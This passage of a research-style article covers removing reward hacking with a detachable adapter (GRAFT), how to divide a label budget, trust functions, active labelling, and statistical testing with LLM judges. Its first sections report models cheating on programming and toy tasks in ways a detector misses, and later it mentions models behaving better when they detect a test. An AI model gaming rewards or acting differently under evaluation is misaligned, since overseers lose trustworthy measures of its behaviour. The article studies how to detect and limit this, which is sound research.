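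The removable adapter can learn more than the flagged form of cheating. With the adapter in place, the Qwen3-8B model cheated on 39.6% of a set of programming problems, up from 11.5% before training, mostly in a way that was impossible in the original task. Removing the adapter brought the rate down to 9.9%. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter hardly affected cheating, and removing it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter's effect therefore depended on what the prompt looked like, as with the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

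### When the anchor matters

In the main Qwen3-8B experiment, leaving out the anchor environment made no significant difference. But without anchor updates, task performance fell to near zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the starting model's level in another.

The anchor can sometimes contain cheating. In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, it was a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings, many of which contained cheating. A little cheating does limited harm there because the training data are fixed. But in reinforcement learning, the kept adapter could learn to cheat in the anchor environment, earn more reward for it and then cheat more. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that developers can check, which would rely on the kind of easy-to-hard generalization that Hase and colleagues studied.

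An anchor can't help if the model has stopped doing the target task honestly. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every prompt. Routing doesn't change the reward, so cheating was still rewarded and the model made no honest attempts for training to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better because they reduced the reward for cheating.

### Why it works, and what remains untested

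Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why GRAFT removes cheating that the detector misses. The first is that once a model earns high rewards from detected cheating, training does little to push it toward discovering other forms. This fits the main experiment, where the undetected forms never became common even before the adapter was removed. If this is the main explanation, GRAFT may work only when the detected form is at least as easy and rewarding as the undetected ones, which is consistent with the result from the swapped arithmetic detector.

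This can't explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, where undetected cheating was already in the data, or the toy tasks where the complete model kept cheating in undetected ways. The other two explanations, described earlier, are that undetected cheating may cause smaller updates and that the removable adapter may receive a larger share of each update. Evidence for the second effect is weak in reinforcement learning. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mainly updated the removable part of their network, but exploratory measurements in the toy tasks showed no such clear separation.

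The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as detectors, not language models acting as judges. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties would fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Each episode was a single response, and no model trained this way had more than eight billion parameters. The missing labels in the larger experiment were random, which is easier to handle than a consistent blind spot. Ward and colleagues varied how much cheating the detector missed but don't report a similar test of false alarms, which would train the adapter that developers later remove on honest work.

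In the reinforcement learning tasks, Ward and colleagues could check for every known form of cheating separately from the detector, so they could count the cases it missed. A developer with only the incomplete detector would see hardly any flagged episodes after either GRAFT or a penalty.

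## Dividing a label budget between training and testing

Without separate checks like those of Ward and colleagues, developers would have to pay people to look for the cheating that a detector misses, using the same label budget that pays for training. The same label can't be used for both training and testing, because a model's success on a case it has trained on is poor evidence of how it will do on others.

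### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between weak and trusted labels. They priced a trusted label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, with the dollar as an arbitrary unit. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. They trained the student, Llama 3 8B, first on weak labels and then on trusted labels for other examples. The table gives its accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no commonsense questions, with the best division they found for each budget.

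| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two worked examples in each prompt | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. When the budget is very small, quantity matters most. The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish teaching the task, and ten weak labels help more than one trusted label. When the budget is large, quality matters most, and weak labels are a waste of money. A mixed regime lies in between, where the developer can buy all the weak labels that are still useful and have some money left for trusted ones. At $257, the best division is about 1,200 weak labels and 135 trusted ones, which spends roughly half the money on each. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money goes to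 weak labels.

Assuming other prices for weak labels changed the pattern little. More accurate weak labels made the mixed regime less pronounced, because weak labels alone then did better. The results depended heavily on the quality of the training labels and hardly at all on the quality of the worked examples in the prompts.

Eliciting knowledge from larger models took fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 trusted examples didn't reliably elicit knowledge from Llama 3 8B, but they elicited most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may already have trained GPT-4o mini in ways that make such questions easy.

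The budgets also don't count some of the trusted labels used. The small model had learned its tasks from 8,000 of them, and finding the best division needed a test set with known answers. A developer without either would have to guess where the mixed regime begins.

### Filtering weak labels with borrowed trusted ones

Trusted labels can also help a developer decide which weak labels to keep. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network, the trust function, to estimate the probability that a weak label is right.

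1. The weak supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The trust function learns to predict these marks from the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of each answer.
3. The supervisor answers new questions that have no trusted labels, and the trust function scores each answer.
4. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

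The trusted labels can therefore come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and then scored answers to five other multiple-choice tests. The table compares students trained on the same number of examples from different sources.

| Task | Supervisor and student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
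| General knowledge | OLMo 2 1B, OLMo 2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Maths | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2 1B, OLMo 2 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

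Students trained on filtered weak labels did nearly as well as those trained on trusted labels in almost every case, though not with the OLMo models on chess. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery starting from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy. For OLMo 2 13B on general knowledge, filtering raised their measure from 12% to 96%. The same results give a PGR of 83% without filtering and 99% with it. PGR is higher because this student was far more accurate than its supervisor before training, and PGR counts that lead as recovery.

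Filtering by the supervisor's own confidence was usually less effective. It gave that student only 75.1%, probably because it keeps mistakes that the supervisor is sure about. On the maths task with Llama, it did worse than no training.

On chess, training on the filtered labels sometimes worked better than training on the trusted ones. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, which helped smaller students. It also kept some moves that the dataset marked wrong but a chess engine rated higher than the official answer. Neither effect explains most of the gain for the largest student.

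The method fails when the task format changes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how often a trust function scores a randomly chosen correct label above a randomly chosen incorrect one. After training on MMLU, the figure was 92% on the other multiple-choice tests, but after training on chess it was 56%, barely better than guessing. A trust function trained on short factual answers might be equally poor at judging an agent's long account of its work.

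It also needs a fair number of trusted labels. On chess, the same measure was 76% with 100 labels, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000. The general knowledge experiments also used the true answers to decide how many weak labels to keep, though not which ones.

A developer could make that decision with a small trusted set from the new task. Suppose *n* trusted labels fall on answers that score above some threshold, and the weak label is wrong in a share *r* of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of wrong labels above that threshold is at most

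*r* + √( ln(1/δ) / (2*n*) )

To guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the labels are wrong, the developer needs 150 checks if all the weak labels turn out to be right, and 600 if 5% are wrong. Comparing many thresholds on the same checks weakens the guarantee, so the developer must then correct the limit. In a trial on held-out data, this procedure kept 16% of the weak labels, and fewer than the target of 10% of those were wrong.

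### When the student labels its own data

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses trusted labels from another dataset to train the student to predict which questions it can answer correctly, rather than which ones the supervisor can. If the student predicts at least an 80% chance of answering a new question correctly, it trains on its own answer, and otherwise it trains on the weak label. The method also moves each weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions. If the weak label gives a 30% probability and the labels of similar questions average 90%, the adjusted label is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 36%.

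With GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy on science questions was 77.9% after plain training on weak labels, 83.3% with this method and 93.4% with trusted labels. The gain was smaller on a reading task, from 65.9% to 68.6%, while trusted labels gave 89.9%. PGR ranged from 15% to 65% across three tasks, and from 41% to 71% with a better supervisor. Trust functions recovered more of the gap, but they were tested on different models and tasks, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

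Both methods assume that a model's signs of being right are much the same on the new task as on the old one. Self-labelling also risks confirmation bias, even when the weak label is correct.

### Choosing which cases to label

So far, the developer has labelled random cases. Active selection tries to make each label more informative by choosing the case first.

Uncertainty sampling is the simplest version. Mallen and Belrose trained the student on weak labels, then bought trusted labels for the examples where its predicted probability was closest to 50%. At a budget of $257 this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, and at the other budgets it made no difference. The method slows the process down because the labellers have to wait until the first stage of training is over.

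Uncertainty sampling misses confident errors because it selects the cases a classifier is least sure about. Suppose a classifier rates 10,000 agent reports. It is unsure about 1,000 and gives 200 polished false reports each a 97% chance of being honest. A developer with 500 labels who used uncertainty sampling would label only reports from the unsure group and check none of those 200. A random sample of 500 would include about ten of them, so it makes sense to pick at least some cases at random.

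Another approach is to train several candidate rules and label the cases on which they disagree. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for human preferences in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They added 100 small networks, or heads, to a reward model, each with different random starting values. The language model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the method chose the pair on which the heads' predictions varied most.

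Looking for disagreement among the heads differs from looking for predictions near 50%. If all 100 heads give reply A a 50% chance of winning, the pair is probably a toss-up and a label will add little. If half the heads predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label will show which half is closer. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the heads disagreed least about "Positive." versus "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" versus "Neutral."

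With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000. This is a large improvement on the gains of two to five times that Asghari and colleagues mention from earlier work, but only part of it came from choosing pairs by disagreement. The standard method collected every comparison on replies from the original model, while the new one kept collecting them as the model improved, which clearly beat the standard method even when pairs weren't chosen by disagreement. The comparisons came from a reward model trained on human feedback, not from people, and the same reward model scored the results. The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

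Other results suggest that choosing cases well can save many labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes an active method at Google Ads that cut by orders of magnitude the data needed to train a model to spot unsafe adverts. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a method with a proven upper limit on the number of comparisons it needs. That limit is close to the lowest possible when preferences aren't too one-sided.

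Measuring disagreement can also miss errors. The 100 heads use the same underlying network and learn from the same labels, so they can all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

A developer can also search for failures directly, for instance by having another model write prompts that might provoke them and paying experts to judge the most suspicious replies. If one suspicious reply in ten is a real failure, 200 labels will find about 20 failures. If failures occur in one ordinary case in 10,000, random checks would need about 200,000 labels to find as many. The failures found this way make valuable training examples because they show what the model gets wrong. But the one-in-ten rate applies only to the replies the search selected, so the developer still needs a random test to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

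### What a clean test rules out

The earlier formula for telling two rules apart with random labels also applies to testing a model. If the model passes all *n* random tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*.

So 300 trusted checks with no failures rule out a failure rate above 1%, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At three hours each, as for the office-cleaning robot, those checks would take one person 45 years. If one of *n* checks finds a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs 47,000 checks for the same assurance. Even then, a model that handles ten million cases a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

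Training labels usually bring diminishing returns, so it can be worth using some of them for testing instead. In the experiments by Mallen and Belrose, cutting the training budget from $4,097 to $1,025 lowered accuracy by five points. A test using the 3,072 trusted labels saved would rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 if it found no failures. That test is probably worth more than the five points for an agent that can delete files, but probably worth less for a model that answers quiz questions.

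The 3/*n* limit applies to one model, fixed before the test. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions that each fail 3% of the time, and tests each on 100 cases. About five versions will pass without a failure, and the developer may well release one of them. We can allow for this choice by dividing the 5% risk among the 100 versions, as in the proof of the Occam bound, which raises the limit to about 7.6/*n*. Further training in response to test failures also changes the model, so the next version needs fresh tests.

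### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Random tests from ordinary use can bound the average failure rate, but some serious failures hardly affect that average. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of a kind that always causes a failure. A sample of 30,000 random tests has only a 26% chance of including even one such request. The same problem arises with models that misbehave mainly when a prompt contains a cue from their training data. If the cue never appears in the period the tests come from, no number of tests from that period will reveal the misbehavior.

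The limit also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they recognize only one in ten, 30,000 clean tests limit the true failure rate to one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If they recognize none, the tests set no limit, so cases nobody can judge are untested even if reviewers have approved thousands of them. The limit doesn't hold either if a model behaves better when it detects a test, because the tests are then not a fair sample of its behaviour in use.

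A cheap detector can reduce the number of expert checks needed, but only when testing for failures that it recognizes. Suppose it flags 1% of episodes, and experts check 300 random flagged episodes without finding a failure. Then at most about 1% of flagged episodes are failures, so flagged failures make up at most about one in 10,000 of all episodes. Without the detector, experts would need about 30,000 checks to establish that limit. They still need nearly that many to establish the same limit for failures among the unflagged 99%.

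### Using an automated judge without trusting it

Developers often use another model to judge millions of outputs, but its judgments may be biased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this bias by combining these judgments with a few trusted labels.

Suppose experts check 500 random answers, and a judge rates the same 500 and 20,000 others. On the 500, their verdicts are as follows.

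| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 375 | 45 |
| Judge rejects | 20 | 60 |

The experts approve 79% of the 500 answers and the judge 84%, so the judge is too lenient by five points. It approves 85% of the other 20,000. By the judge's standard, then, the 500 answers were slightly worse than usual, and we can adjust the experts' figure for that:

estimate = experts' average on the few + λ · (judge's average on the many − judge's average on the few)

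With λ = 1, the estimate is 79% + 1% = 80%. Both of the judge's averages have the same expected bias, so subtracting one from the other cancels it on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is.

Adding the judge's labels reduces the random error. With the experts' labels alone, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives 1.6 points for λ = 1, and most of the remaining error comes from the 65 answers on which the judge and the experts disagree. The standard error is lowest, at 1.5 points, when λ is about 0.63, which gives the judge's labels less weight. The estimate is then 79.6%, as precise as one from about 740 expert labels without a judge.

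According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), when the judge has rated far more cases than the experts, the share of trusted labels saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. In the example ρ² is about 0.33, so the judge saves a third of the labels even though it agrees with the experts 87% of the time. A judge whose scores are negatively correlated with the experts' can save just as many labels, because λ can be negative.

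They tested the method on six sets of machine translations, using 20 to 200 human scores to compare pairs of systems. With one automated judge alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With PPI, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. When there are few trusted labels, though, the standard test can too often find differences that don't exist. Gao, Sicilia and Shi recommend a permutation test, which is more reliable in small samples but less likely to detect a real difference.

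They also found that comparing two systems on different inputs raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. Developers should therefore use the same inputs for both systems where possible.

### The factor-of-two limit

Judges are least helpful for the newest models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge no better than the model it judges can save at most half of the trusted labels.

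Suppose the model is right on a share *b* of cases, and the judge agrees with the trusted labels on a share *a* of its verdicts. If 0.5 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*, then ρ² ≤ 0.5. Since *n* trusted labels combined with a judge are worth at most *n*/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels alone, the judge can at best double their value. More verdicts from the same judge don't raise this limit.

Suppose a model and its judge are each right 90% of the time, so they make equally many errors. In the best case, the judge catches every failure and all its errors are rejections of good answers, so it raises one false alarm for each real failure. This gives ρ² = 0.44, which makes each trusted label worth 1.8 labels. As both become more accurate, this best-case value approaches two but never reaches it.

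High agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. A judge that rejects a random 10% of this model's answers agrees with the experts 82% of the time and gives the right average, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. Relying on a judge's scores alone can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some others. The judge marks a model down whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

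In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the best possible gain with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities raised the gain a little, to just over two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model about 5% less accurate than itself.

The theorem assumes that trusted labels are yes-or-no verdicts on random cases, that the estimate is right on average, and that the method uses only the scores, not the content of the cases. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task, because otherwise the judge could be more accurate than the model. If the judge makes a fraction *e* as many mistakes as the model, the limit for PPI becomes 2/*e*, so a judge with a quarter of the mistakes could make each trusted label worth up to eight. Judges could outperform the model where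 checking is much easier than doing, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. The limit applies equally to hurried human raters.

### Newer ways to combine judges and people

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, used as a judge, agreed with people on only 68% of comparisons between chatbot replies. Its method trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree and uses the judge's labels only in those cases, much as a trust function filters weak labels for training.

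*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. A developer with good grounds for limits on those rates has information that the factor-of-two theorem doesn't account for. If the limits are wrong, the estimate may be biased.

Most versions of PPI require the developer to fix the sampling plan in advance, which rules out the active methods described above. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this restriction for rankings. The developer can choose which models to compare next based on earlier results, and the confidence intervals remain valid even if the assumed model of people's preferences is wrong.

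Rare failures still take many labels to test for. Even if each trusted label were twice as informative, a test that needs 30,000 checks would still need 15,000. To rely on a judge's verdicts instead, the developer would have to know what share of failures the judge misses. By the 3/*n* rule, the judge would have to catch all of 30 known failures to show that it misses fewer than about 10%. If failures occur in one case in 10,000, finding 30 by random checks would take about 300,000 labels. Developers can stage failures and see whether the judge catches them, but a judge may catch staged failures more easily than ones that nobody has thought of.
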